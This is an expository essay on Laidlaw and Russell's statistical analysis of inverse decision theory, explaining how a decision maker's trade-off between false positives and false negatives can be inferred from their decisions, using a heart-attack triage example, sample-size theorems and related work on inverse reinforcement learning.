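# Laidlaw and Russell on learning human preferences from decisions under uncertainty

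## The problem of inferring what a person values from yes-or-no decisions

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what a person values from what they say, how they rate things or what they do. Inverse decision theory (IDT) is the part that deals with one-off decisions. An observer watches someone make many separate choices, such as a doctor deciding which patients to treat, and tries to infer the person's loss function, meaning how bad the person considers each kind of mistake. In 2021 Laidlaw and Russell gave the first statistical analysis of this problem in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Their main finding is that, in their model, a person's values are easier to learn when the decisions are more uncertain, and someone who is never in doubt reveals nothing about how they weigh one mistake against another. This is surprising because uncertainty about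 the facts would seem to make the evidence harder to interpret, since a strange decision might come from strange values or just from poor information.

Asking people what they value, rather than inferring it from their decisions, is difficult, at least in medicine. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, point out that researchers can often work out the probabilities needed for a medical decision, but the losses are hard to specify, especially when they have to cover both patients' health and money. *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* reports significant drawbacks in asking patients abstract questions, and instead infers their preferences from the timing of liver transplants from living donors. A doctor probably has no figure in mind for how many needless treatments would be as bad as one missed heart attack, but makes decisions that weigh these harms against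 each other several times a shift.

Engineers also train machines to copy what people do without asking why, but this causes trouble when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax is among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past records are little help in predicting what drivers would do under a lower one. Economists estimated what drivers want and used those estimates to compute the effects of other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Similarly, if doctors get a better blood test for heart attacks, a doctor's past decisions will be a poor guide to future ones,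 but the doctor's view of how bad it is to miss a heart attack should stay the same.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard tool for inferring what a person values from behaviour that unfolds over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Russell and Andrew Ng introduced it in 2000, and Russell has since proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn what humans value. It is useful when nobody can write down the reward function, as in Rawat and Rust's example of getting a robot to scramble an egg. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic,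 distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

A basic difficulty in IRL is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Many current versions of IRL rule this out by assuming that people choose with some noise but pick better actions more often. An observer can then use how often people choose each action to compute how much better one action is than another in the same situation, including everything that follows from it. But the observer still can't tell how much of that advantage comes immediately and how much comes later.

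Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for this noisy kind of choice, following results from 2002 and 2021. Suppose that the observer knows how the environment responds to each action, and knows the discount factor β by which the person marks down rewards one step in the future. Then two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour if and only if, for some function Φ of the state,

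r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the state that comes next and E the average over the possible next states. Researchers call the added terms potential shaping: they pay a bonus for being in a state and take it back, discounted, from whatever action led there. With β = 0.9, a bonus of 10 for being at the office comes with a charge of 9 one step earlier, and the two cancel. Only the bonus for the starting state survives, and no choice affects that.

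Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With ten states and three actions in each, there are thirty unknown rewards. The observer has only twenty independent choice frequencies, because the three frequencies in each state must sum to 1. The ten missing numbers are the ten values of Φ, and more data from the same environment cannot determine them.

This matters only when the environment changes. Two reward functions that agreed perfectly before can then predict different behaviour, as Rawat and Rust explain, and predicting behaviour in new circumstances was a large part of the reason for wanting the rewards. An observer who can watch the person in two environments that respond to actions differently enough can recover the rewards up to a constant. Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state beforehand. Kang notes that a well-known study of when to replace bus engines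 did this for replacement, taking the cost of a new engine as given. If the fixed figure is wrong, the other estimated rewards can be wrong too, even though the model still fits the data perfectly.

### Inverse decision theory before 2021

Inverse decision theory (IDT) treats each decision separately, with no passage of time, so there are no later rewards to confuse with present ones. It also drops the assumption, common in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), that the person can see the true state of the world.

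The method comes from medicine. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) proposed it in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening* as a way to find the costs that an established procedure implies. They applied it to screening for precancerous changes of the cervix, in which a positive smear test leads to a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), a positive colposcopy to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy to treatment. They assumed that this sequence was the best available policy, took the accuracy of each test from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, and solved for the costs that would make the sequence optimal. The result was a set of bounds. For example, treating women on the basis of the colposcopy alone would be better than the standard sequence if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the added cost of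 a biopsy, so anyone who considers the standard sequence optimal must put that loss at 1.4 times or more.

Kalatu Davies, a member of the group, wrote a thesis on the method in 2005, and Swartz and colleagues published their journal article in 2006. They looked for the region of possible losses in which the standard procedure is optimal, and found evidence in the procedure's favour. A year later Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, concluded that the same procedure was probably not optimal, and that a confirmatory biopsy for every patient with a positive smear would be better. The group's conflicting conclusions illustrate a limit of the method. The analysis reveals the losses behind a decision rule only if the rule is optimal. Otherwise it describes the losses that someone would need to have in order to defend the rule,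 and one can then ask whether those are reasonable. The observer therefore needs some other reason to think that the rule is optimal before inferring anyone's values from it.

The medical group estimated the accuracy of the tests by Bayesian methods, but their decision rule was an accepted protocol that they could write down in full. Someone watching an actual doctor has only a finite record of past cases and what the doctor did in each. Laidlaw and Russell therefore ask whether such a record determines the loss function and, if so, how many decisions the observer needs. They first posted the paper in June 2021 under a different title, and it became a spotlight paper at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

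### The model

Laidlaw and Russell's example is a doctor in an emergency department who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The case x is all the information the doctor has, including symptoms, age and test results. The decision is 1 (treat) or 0 (send home). The correct decision Y, which the doctor cannot see, is 1 if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 if not. The posterior probability q(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given x. If 30 in 100 patients who look the same to the doctor are having a heart attack, q(x) = 0.3.

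There are four possible combinations of decision and correct answer, each with a cost. In the symbol for a cost, the first index is the decision and the second is the correct answer, so that C10 is the cost of treating a healthy patient. Suppose that treatment costs 2 whoever receives it, that missing a heart attack costs 20, and that sending a healthy patient home costs nothing:

| | Heart attack (Y = 1) | No heart attack (Y = 0) |
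|---|---|---|
| Treat | C11 = 2 | C10 = 2 |
| Send home | C01 = 20 | C00 = 0 |

An observer does not need all four numbers to predict the doctor's decisions. The doctor has no control over whether the patient is having a heart attack, so only the differences within each column count. For a healthy patient, the wrong decision costs C10 − C00 = 2 more than the right one. For a patient with a heart attack, it costs C01 − C11 = 18 more. The unit of cost is arbitrary as well, so one can divide both differences by their sum, 20. The false positive then costs 0.1 and the false negative 0.9. The cost of the false positive on this scale is the loss parameter c:

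c = (C10 − C00) / (C10 + C01 − C00 − C11) = 2/20 = 0.1.

Only the avoidable part of the loss from a missed heart attack should count. That part is 18, because a patient with a heart attack incurs a loss of 2 even when the doctor makes the right decision. This gives c = 2/(2 + 18) = 0.1, not the 2/22 that results from comparing the two mistakes directly. A doctor with c = 0.1 considers one missed heart attack as bad as nine needless treatments.

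The observer can never learn the rest of the table from the doctor's decisions. A doctor whose losses are all a hundred times larger makes exactly the same decisions, and so does one who assigns an extra loss of 50 to every heart attack, treated or not. IDT therefore has an ambiguity much like potential shaping, but milder. The extra 50 would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing heart attacks, but it doesn't affect whom the doctor should treat, even if the mix of patients changes completely.

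The optimal rule follows from comparing two expected losses. Treating is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is c(1 − q). Sending the patient home is a mistake only if there is a heart attack, so its expected loss is (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q.

The term −cq appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves c ≤ q, so the doctor should treat when q(x) is at least c. With c = 0.1 and a patient at q = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.07 for treating and 0.27 for sending the patient home, so the doctor treats. At q = 0.04 the losses are 0.096 and 0.036, so the doctor sends the patient home. At q = 0.1 both losses are 0.09, and the doctor has no reason to prefer either option. The value of c, which the observer wants to know, is therefore the level of risk at which the doctor's decision switches.

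This way of measuring values is older than IDT. *Decision Theory in Medicine* credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with joining value and probability in a single theory of decisions in 1944. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over water might think coffee nearly as good as tea, or barely better than water. If they can choose between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise, the p at which they switch to the lottery shows how far up the scale from water to tea the coffee lies. The doctor in the example also chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery. Treating costs 2 whatever the truth is, while sending the patient home costs either 0 or 20. Switching at q = 0.1 places the cost of treatment a tenth of the way from 0 to 20. Unlike an experimenter,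 who can set the odds of a lottery, someone observing a doctor is limited to the patients who come in.

### What the model assumes

The step from observed decisions to c depends on three assumptions:

- **The correct decision is always better than the wrong one.** In symbols, C00 < C10 and C11 < C01. This puts c strictly between 0 and 1. It would fail for a treatment so harmful that even patients with a heart attack did better without it.
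- **The person minimises expected loss.** The doctor must have the right probabilities as well as act consistently on them. A doctor with c = 0.2 who believes every risk to be twice what it is will treat from a true risk of 0.1 upwards, and will look just like an accurate doctor with c = 0.1.
- **The observer knows the joint distribution of cases and correct answers.** That is, the observer knows how often each kind of case occurs and how often the correct answer in it is "yes", and so can compute q(x) for every patient. The observer then needs to see only the case and the decision, and never has to learn whether a particular patient really had a heart attack.

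In this notation, the four costs also do not depend on x, so a missed heart attack counts the same in a patient of 40 as in one of 90. If the doctor weighs the two cases differently, no single c describes the doctor's preferences, and the observer would have to separate the patients by age and estimate c for each group.

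## Estimating the trade-off when the person decides optimally

Suppose the doctor makes no errors of judgement, treating every patient whose risk is at least c and sending everyone else home. The observer can then estimate c by computing q(x) for each past patient, sorting the patients by q, and finding where the decisions change from "no" to "yes". The true c must be higher than the highest q among the patients the doctor sent home, and no higher than the lowest q among those the doctor treated.

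Suppose the doctor sees six patients with risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.85, and treats only the last three. Then c lies between 0.07 and 0.12, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack as bad as between 7 and 13 needless treatments. The observer would learn just as much from the patients at 0.07 and 0.12 alone. If the doctor had treated the patient at 0.05 and sent home the one at 0.07, no value of c would fit these decisions, and the observer would have to allow for systematic errors.

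### How many decisions are enough

The observer first chooses ε, the largest acceptable error in c, and δ, the acceptable risk of a larger error. The number of decisions needed also depends on p_c, the density of cases near the threshold. It is defined so that at least a share p_c × ε of all cases have q between c and c + ε, and at least the same share have q between c − ε and c. If all risks from 0 to 1 are equally common, p_c = 1. With c = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, 5% of patients then have a risk between 0.05 and 0.10, and another 5% have a risk between 0.10 and 0.15.

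Laidlaw and Russell proved (Theorem 4.2) that any estimate consistent with the record is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

The proof considers patients whose q is within ε of c. If the record contains one just above c, the doctor treated that patient, so the estimate can't be more than ε too high. Likewise, a patient just below c keeps the estimate from being more than ε too low. The estimate can therefore be off by more than ε only if one of these two kinds of patient is missing from the record. Each patient has a chance of at least p_c ε of being just above c, so the chance that none of m patients is just above c is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−p_c ε m). With the required m, this is at most δ/2. The same bound holds for patients just below c, so the chance that either kind is missing is at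 most δ.

For a 5% risk of failure (δ = 0.05), the formula gives these numbers:

| Acceptable error ε | Density p_c | Decisions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 369 |

An error of 0.05 is quite large for a doctor with c = 0.1, because it leaves open whether a missed heart attack is as bad as 6 needless treatments or 19. An error of 0.01 narrows the range to between 8 and 10. Halving the error takes only twice as many decisions, compared with the four times as many respondents needed to halve the error of an opinion poll.

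No other method of estimation could do much better, because Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.11 gives a lower bound that matches the formula up to a constant factor. For example, two doctors with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 differ only over patients whose risks lie between those values. If such patients make up 1% of the total, there is a 37% chance that a record of 100 decisions contains none of them. Both doctors would then have produced the same record, and any estimate the observer makes from it will be wrong by at least 0.05 for one of them.

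### A test on language models

An estimate of a real doctor's c is hard to check because nobody knows the true value. Language models partly avoid this problem, because researchers can tell a model how to weigh the two mistakes and then try to recover that weighing from its decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, giving 1,248 written descriptions of patients to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs, and asked in a separate query whether to send the patient to an emergency department. They then estimated the threshold that best explained the decisions. Some decisions didn't fit any single threshold, so they fitted a smooth curve instead of a sharp cutoff.

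They told the models that missing an emergency was anywhere from a hundredth as bad as a needless referral to a hundred times as bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, for example, the threshold is 1/11. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering came close to the stated ratio over most of the range. Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes, and the smallest GPT and DeepSeek models hardly moved when they answered without reasoning. The close matches are good evidence for the method, but the poor ones are harder to interpret because a model may have failed to adopt the ratio it was given.

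Yamin and colleagues also replaced one of the assumptions in Laidlaw and Russell's model by comparing each decision with the probability that the language model itself had stated, so they didn't need to know the true q. This helped because most of the models' probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often patients needed emergency care. The recovered ratio therefore describes how a model acts on the probabilities it states.

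### Why certain cases reveal nothing about c

Laidlaw and Russell illustrate the role of uncertainty with the decision to quarantine someone who may have a dangerous disease. One official thinks that releasing an infected person is 99 times as bad as detaining a healthy one, which gives c = 0.01. Another thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which gives c = 0.5. If a perfect test shows who is infected, both officials quarantine everyone who tests positive and release everyone else. If the test is imperfect and someone has a 10% chance of being infected, the first official orders quarantine and the second does not.

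Corollary 4.12 gives the general argument. If every q is 0 or 1, then any c strictly between 0 and 1 is above every q that is 0 and below every q that is 1. Two people with different values of c therefore make the same decision in every case. However many decisions the observer sees, they can conclude only that c is between 0 and 1, which was already an assumption of the model.

As long as every case stays certain, c makes no difference to what people do, and there is no need to know it. It starts to matter if the quarantine officials run out of perfect tests, or if someone builds a system to make the decisions at a border post with worse equipment. Nobody can tell from the old record what either official would want in those cases. If the system uses a guess of c = 0.5 for a doctor whose true c is 0.1, it will send home patients with a risk of 0.3. By the doctor's standards, sending each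 such patient home has an expected loss of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for treating them, and the difference is as bad as two needless treatments.

Something similar happens when uncertain cases exist but few of them lie near c. The observer needs many decisions to estimate c precisely, but an imprecise estimate does little harm because it leads to the wrong decision only for the few patients between the estimate and the true value. It would do more harm if such patients later became common.

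### Spread matters more than the amount of uncertainty

More uncertainty does not always help the observer estimate c. If every patient had a risk of exactly 0.5, the doctor would be as uncertain as possible about all of them. But a doctor with c = 0.1 and a doctor with c = 0.4 would both treat everyone. The observer would learn only whether c is above 0.5, and would learn that from the first decision.

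The observer needs cases with risks spread around c. In these cases the two options have nearly equal expected losses, so a slightly different c would change the decision. The facts need not be very uncertain. If a doctor has c = 0.1, the observer learns much more from the decision about a patient with a risk of 0.09 than from the decision about one with a risk of 0.5, even though the doctor is far more confident about the first patient's condition.

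Cases where the outcome is certain don't make the estimate worse either, but they do mean the observer needs more decisions in total. If nine patients in ten have an obvious diagnosis and the risks of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 0.1, and the observer needs the 738 decisions in the table instead of 74, because only about 74 of the 738 will be uncertain.

Gaps in the spread are more serious. Suppose the doctor relies on a test that sorts patients into three groups, with risks of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats the upper two groups, and the observer concludes that c is between 0.02 and 0.2. More patients from these groups will never narrow this range. Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply for a small ε here, because no patients have a risk close to c.

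### What sure choices can reveal

The impossibility result also depends on the kind of choice in the model. One of the two options is correct, and the model assumes that everyone who knows which one is correct prefers it. The doctor never has to give up one good thing for another, so the decisions can't show how the doctor would weigh them.

Outside this model, people often have to give something up even when they know what each option will bring. If an employer offers someone an extra day off for $150 less pay, the person's answer shows whether the day is worth more than $150 to them. *The Value of Time in the United States* reports two large experiments on choices of this kind with the ride-hailing company Lyft. Someone who pays $2 more for a car that comes six minutes sooner values an hour at $20 or more. Economists varied prices and waiting times at random, and from more than 14 million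 observations estimated that an hour is worth about $19 to riders. The variation in prices and waiting times made it possible to estimate the trade-off, as the spread of risks does in the doctor's case.

Even c could be inferred from choices with certain outcomes if the doctor were choosing between whole policies. Suppose that over a year one policy would miss one heart attack and treat ten people needlessly, while another would miss two and treat two needlessly. A doctor who prefers the first must consider one more missed heart attack worse than eight more needless treatments, so c is below 1/9. Researchers have tried asking experts to compare tables of error rates like these, but Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo argue in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (2023) that people may find this harder than deciding individual cases.

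Other choices without uncertainty, like the one between tea, coffee and water, show only the order of someone's preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where the order is not enough to determine the best decision. A safe action brings a reward of 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10, and a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't show whether it is.

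Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) proved general results of this kind for behaviour over time in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They showed that in some environments, error-free comparisons between known sequences of events reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Choices between lotteries over complete sequences reveal more, because they determine the rewards of everything that can happen in the environment, up to the choice of unit and a restricted form of potential shaping.

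Skalse and colleagues found that the kind of noise many versions of IRL assume can also reveal strength of preference, so noisy choices between sure outcomes can be more informative than perfect ones. But this depends heavily on having the right formula for the noise, and many other patterns of error would not give the same information.

### Choosing the cases instead of waiting for them

The numbers in the table are for an observer who watches whatever cases come in. The observer learns nothing from most of them, because their risks are far from c. Robertson and colleagues asked how much faster the observer could learn by choosing the cases, and found that the best strategy is to keep halving the range of possible values.

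For the doctor with c = 0.1, the observer starts with a patient whose risk is 0.5. The doctor treats, so c is at most 0.5. The doctor also treats the next two patients, at 0.25 and 0.125, but sends home the fourth, at 0.0625. So c is between 0.0625 and 0.125, and the midpoint, 0.094, is close to the true value. Whatever c is, four questions always bring the midpoint within 0.05 of it, and six bring it within 0.01. With p_c = 1, a passive observer needs up to 74 decisions to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and up to 369 to get within 0.01. Each additional question halves the largest possible error, so the advantage over passive observation grows quickly as the observer demands more precision.

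These figures assume that the doctor always answers correctly. A single wrong answer could send the search permanently into the wrong half. Robertson and colleagues therefore use a version that never rules out any value. If the observer treats each answer as 75% likely to be correct, then after a "yes" at 0.5 it assigns 75% probability to values of c below 0.5 and 25% to values above. The next question is at the new median, which is 0.33 instead of 0.25. The error still shrinks geometrically if the doctor is equally reliable at every level of risk. If the doctor becomes less reliable close to the threshold, which seems more realistic, the observer has to repeat questions and take the majority answer, and progress is slower.

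Robertson and colleagues tested the method on 569 records from a breast cancer dataset, each with 30 measurements. The simulated decision makers had access to only a random subset of the measurements. When they used 15 measurements, the average error after 15 observed decisions was 0.176 for passive IDT and 0.063 for the method that chose its cases. After 30 decisions, the errors were 0.174 and 0.046.

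The passive method's lack of progress is surprising, since Theorem 4.2 suggests that twice as many decisions should roughly halve the error. Perhaps few records had a risk near the threshold, as benign and malignant tumours in this dataset are fairly easy to tell apart. Missing measurements are probably not the main reason, because the passive error was no lower when the simulations used all 30. The comparison is also limited because the "true" threshold was itself an estimate, which the researchers got by applying passive IDT to the whole training set.

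None of the experiments used human subjects, so it is unknown how well the method works with real doctors. The method also requires a supply of cases with any desired q. In the experiments, the researchers searched the dataset for the closest match. In a hospital where every diagnosis is certain, there would be no suitable patients, so choosing patients would help no more than watching. The observer could make up patients with the right risks, but what doctors say they would do for imaginary patients might differ from what they do for real ones.

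## Estimating the trade-off when the person makes systematic errors

Suppose the doctor treated a patient with a risk of 0.08 and sent home one with a risk of 0.3. No value of c fits both decisions. The doctor may have slipped, or may be ignoring some information about the case. The observer has to assume something about the errors before estimating c, because different assumptions can lead to different estimates.

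### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who assumes nothing about a person's errors can learn nothing about what the person values. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person in a second environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because every reward function still has a planner that fits the behaviour in both environments.

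Choosing the simplest explanation that fits is not enough, because some of the simplest explanations are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann found this when they measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. In one such explanation, the person wants nothing and acts out of habit. In another, the person's only wish is to do what they do. Every explanation also has an opposite of about the same length. A doctor who wants to save patients and usually succeeds behaves just like one who wants to harm them but usually saves them by mistake, and the program for the second doctor needs only two extra minus signs.

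Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, less convincingly, that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the useless ones, because it must include many details of human biases. A reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce behaviour as complicated as a person's. Either way, there is still the problem of ruling out the opposite explanation, in which the person's preferences are reversed and they consistently act against them.

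The observer therefore needs assumptions about what the person wants or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Laidlaw and Russell already make one, that the correct decision is always better than the wrong one, which rules out a doctor who wants to harm patients. To allow for systematic errors, the observer also has to assume something about how the doctor makes them.

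### Treating errors as random

The noise that many versions of IRL assume usually takes the form of Boltzmann choice. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(β × value), as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain. If β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection. For the doctor, the expected loss from treating is lower than that from sending the patient home by (1 − c)q − c(1 − q) = q − c, so

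P(treat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(q − c))).

With c = 0.1 and β = 20, the doctor treats 40% of patients at a risk of 0.08 and 98% of those at 0.3. A few contradictory decisions are therefore expected in a long record and are no cause for concern. But if the doctor sends home every patient at 0.3 who complains of nausea, the errors follow a pattern that random slips cannot explain.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour. Treating the errors as random, by assuming Boltzmann choice, sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

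Theoretical work on IRL also gives reason for caution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Boltzmann model is robust to many departures from its assumptions, while the model of perfect choice is robust to none. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even very mild errors in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

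### When the observer knows what the person ignores

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of decision rules that the doctor is able or willing to consider, and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. The class may leave out the rule that would be best overall. For example, a busy doctor might go by symptoms alone and never look at the blood test. Suppose every patient has either chest pain or nausea:

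| Symptom | Blood test | Share of patients with this symptom | Risk given both | Risk given the symptom alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Negative | 80% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Chest pain | Positive | 20% | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Nausea | Negative | 90% | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| Nausea | Positive | 10% | 0.3 | 0.048 |

The last column averages over the test results. For chest pain, the average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.2. A doctor with c = 0.1 who considers only symptoms treats everyone with chest pain, including those at 0.08, and sends home everyone with nausea, including those at 0.3. This explains the contradictory decisions. An observer who knows that the doctor ignores the test can conclude that c is between 0.048 and 0.2.

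Laidlaw and Russell call the figures in the last column induced posterior probabilities. In general, a patient's induced posterior probability is the value of c at which the best rule in the class switches from treating that patient to sending them home. For a doctor who ignores some features, it is the probability of a heart attack given the features the doctor uses. The observer computes it for every patient and looks for the threshold as before. Theorem 4.7 gives the same sample size as for an optimal doctor, ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε), except that p_c now measures how often the induced probability is close to c. The induced probability takes only two values in the table, so observing more patients would never narrow the range.

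This method works only if the best rules in the class are monotone, meaning that as c rises, the doctor may stop treating some patients but never starts treating others. Rules that use a fixed set of features meet this condition, as do rules that treat everyone above some cutoff on a score, even a badly designed score. A doctor who considers only two rules, "treat chest pain" and "treat positive tests", might not meet it. If the two symptoms in the table are equally common, treating chest pain is better when c is below about 0.049, and treating positive tests is better when c is above that. As c rises past 0.049, the doctor stops treating patients with chest pain and a negative test but starts treating those with nausea and a positive one. The observer then can't put the patients in a single order and look for a threshold.

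An error can even make c easier to learn. If the blood test were perfect, every q would be 0 or 1, and an optimal doctor would reveal nothing about c. A doctor who never looks at the test still decides under uncertainty, and so can reveal c. Chan and colleagues found something similar with simulated drivers who had one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half the observer's uncertainty. But the observer has to know what the error is to benefit from it.

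### When the observer does not know what the person ignores

Usually the observer doesn't know which features the doctor uses, and has to consider a family of hypothesis classes, such as one for each possible set of features. The observer then looks for a class and a value of c that together reproduce every decision in the record. The family can't include every possible class, because a class containing only the rule that the doctor actually follows would fit the decisions with any value of c.

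Theorem 4.10 gives conditions under which this estimate is within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of decisions that suffices is

m ≈ (α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)) / p_c.

The formula shows how the number grows but doesn't give an exact figure. It contains two new quantities:

- **The VC dimension, d,** measures how flexible the rules in the family are. It is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of decisions. For thresholds on q it is 1, because a threshold can produce either decision for one patient, but with two patients no threshold treats only the one at lower risk. The more flexible the rules are, the more easily a wrong one can fit the record by luck.
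- **The smoothness parameter, α,** limits how suddenly a wrong class can stop imitating the doctor. The minimum disagreement is the smallest share of patients on which the doctor's rule differs from any of the best rules in the wrong class. If the doctor's c changed to c′, this share could grow by a factor of at most 1 + α|c′ − c|.

The formula contains 1/ε² because the observer no longer knows which probability the doctor is acting on. If the doctor is optimal, one patient just above c and one just below are enough to estimate c closely. If the doctor makes systematic errors, a long record guarantees only that the fitted rule disagrees with the doctor's on few patients.

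To bound the error in the estimate of c, Laidlaw and Russell consider the patients whose treatment would change if c rose by ε/2. These patients make up about p_c ε/2 of all patients, and their average risk is close to c. A similar group for the fitted rule has an average risk at or above the estimate of c. If the two groups contain almost the same patients, the estimate can't be far above c, and a similar argument shows that it can't be far below. But the groups are small, so a disagreement over a share r of all patients can shift the average by about r/(p_c ε). To keep this shift below ε, r must be below about p_c ε², and guaranteeing such close agreement takes about 1/(p_c ε²) decisions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many decisions, as in an opinion poll.

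Systematic errors can make the trade-off harder to estimate. Laidlaw and Russell (Theorem D.1) construct an example with two people, one who uses a single feature and one who also gives a little weight to a second. With ε = 0.01 and p_c = 0.1, their values of c are 0.50 and 0.54, but they make different decisions in only 2 of every 10,000 cases. After 10,000 decisions, there is still a 14% chance that none of these cases has come up, and the observer then cannot tell which person made the decisions. If the person were optimal and p_c were the same, 3,689 decisions would be enough for 95% confidence.

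The number of decisions also has to grow with the flexibility of the family. Theorem D.2 gives examples in which the observer needs at least about √d / (p_c ε) decisions. If d is large, doubling it raises this lower bound by only about 40%, but roughly doubles the number of decisions that Theorem 4.10 shows is enough. Laidlaw and Russell left the exact number as an open problem.

If the doctor uses only a few features, the observer can choose the rule that fits the record with the fewest features. For a doctor who uses s of n available features, Lemma E.1 replaces d in the formula with a multiple of s × ln n. The logarithm appears because the VC dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of possible feature sets, and there are at most (n + 1)^s sets of s or fewer features. Laidlaw and Russell show that the VC dimension is at most 1 + 2s log₂(n + 1). This bound is about 41 for three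 features out of 100. It roughly doubles, to about 81, if the doctor uses six features out of 100 or three out of 10,000.

By Lemma E.2, the smoothness assumption holds for sets of features if every other set either gives exactly the same probabilities as the doctor's set or leads only to rules that differ from the doctor's on at least a minimum share ζ of patients. In that case, α = M/ζ, where M is the highest density of the induced probability.

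Features that almost duplicate each other can therefore make this α large. If the doctor uses one of two blood tests that disagree on one patient in a thousand, ζ is at most 0.001 and α is at least 1,000. With ε = 0.01, the term α/ε is at least 100,000, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε².

### Different values behind identical decisions

Without the smoothness condition, even an unlimited record of decisions may not determine c. In Laidlaw and Russell's example (Lemma D.3), each case has two features between −1 and 1, which always have the same sign. Anna looks only at feature 1 and has c = 2/5, while Ben looks only at feature 2 and has c = 3/5. The probability that "yes" is correct is 2/5 given only that feature 1 is zero, and 3/5 given only that feature 2 is zero. Each probability rises with its feature, so Anna and Ben both switch from "no" to "yes" at zero. Because the features share a sign,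 they make the same decision in every case, even though Anna considers a false negative 1.5 times as bad as a false positive and Ben considers it only two thirds as bad.

If Anna's c were 0.45, she would switch at about 0.09, and no cutoff on feature 2 would reproduce her decisions. The minimum disagreement would rise from zero to a positive number, which no value of α allows. A single case with a positive feature 1 and a negative feature 2 would distinguish Anna from Ben, but no such case occurs, so the observer would have to find out in some other way which feature each of them looks at.

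### Assuming only that the person is nearly optimal

Lemma C.1 shows that c can remain unidentified if we assume only that the doctor's expected loss is within some small amount Δ of the lowest possible. Suppose that one doctor has c = 0.3 and another has c = 0.7, and that both treat patients whose risk is 0.3 or higher. If hardly any patients have risks between 0.3 and 0.7, the doctor with c = 0.7 loses almost nothing by using the wrong threshold, so both doctors are nearly optimal even though they make identical decisions.

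This is a worst case, because so few patients have risks near the threshold. If there are more of them, being nearly optimal does limit how far the doctor's threshold can be from c. Suppose the doctor treats from a risk of t upwards instead of c. Each patient with a risk q between t and c adds an excess loss of |q − c|. With a constant density p_c, the average excess loss over all patients is p_c(t − c)²/2. If this is at most Δ, then

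|t − c| ≤ √(2Δ/p_c).

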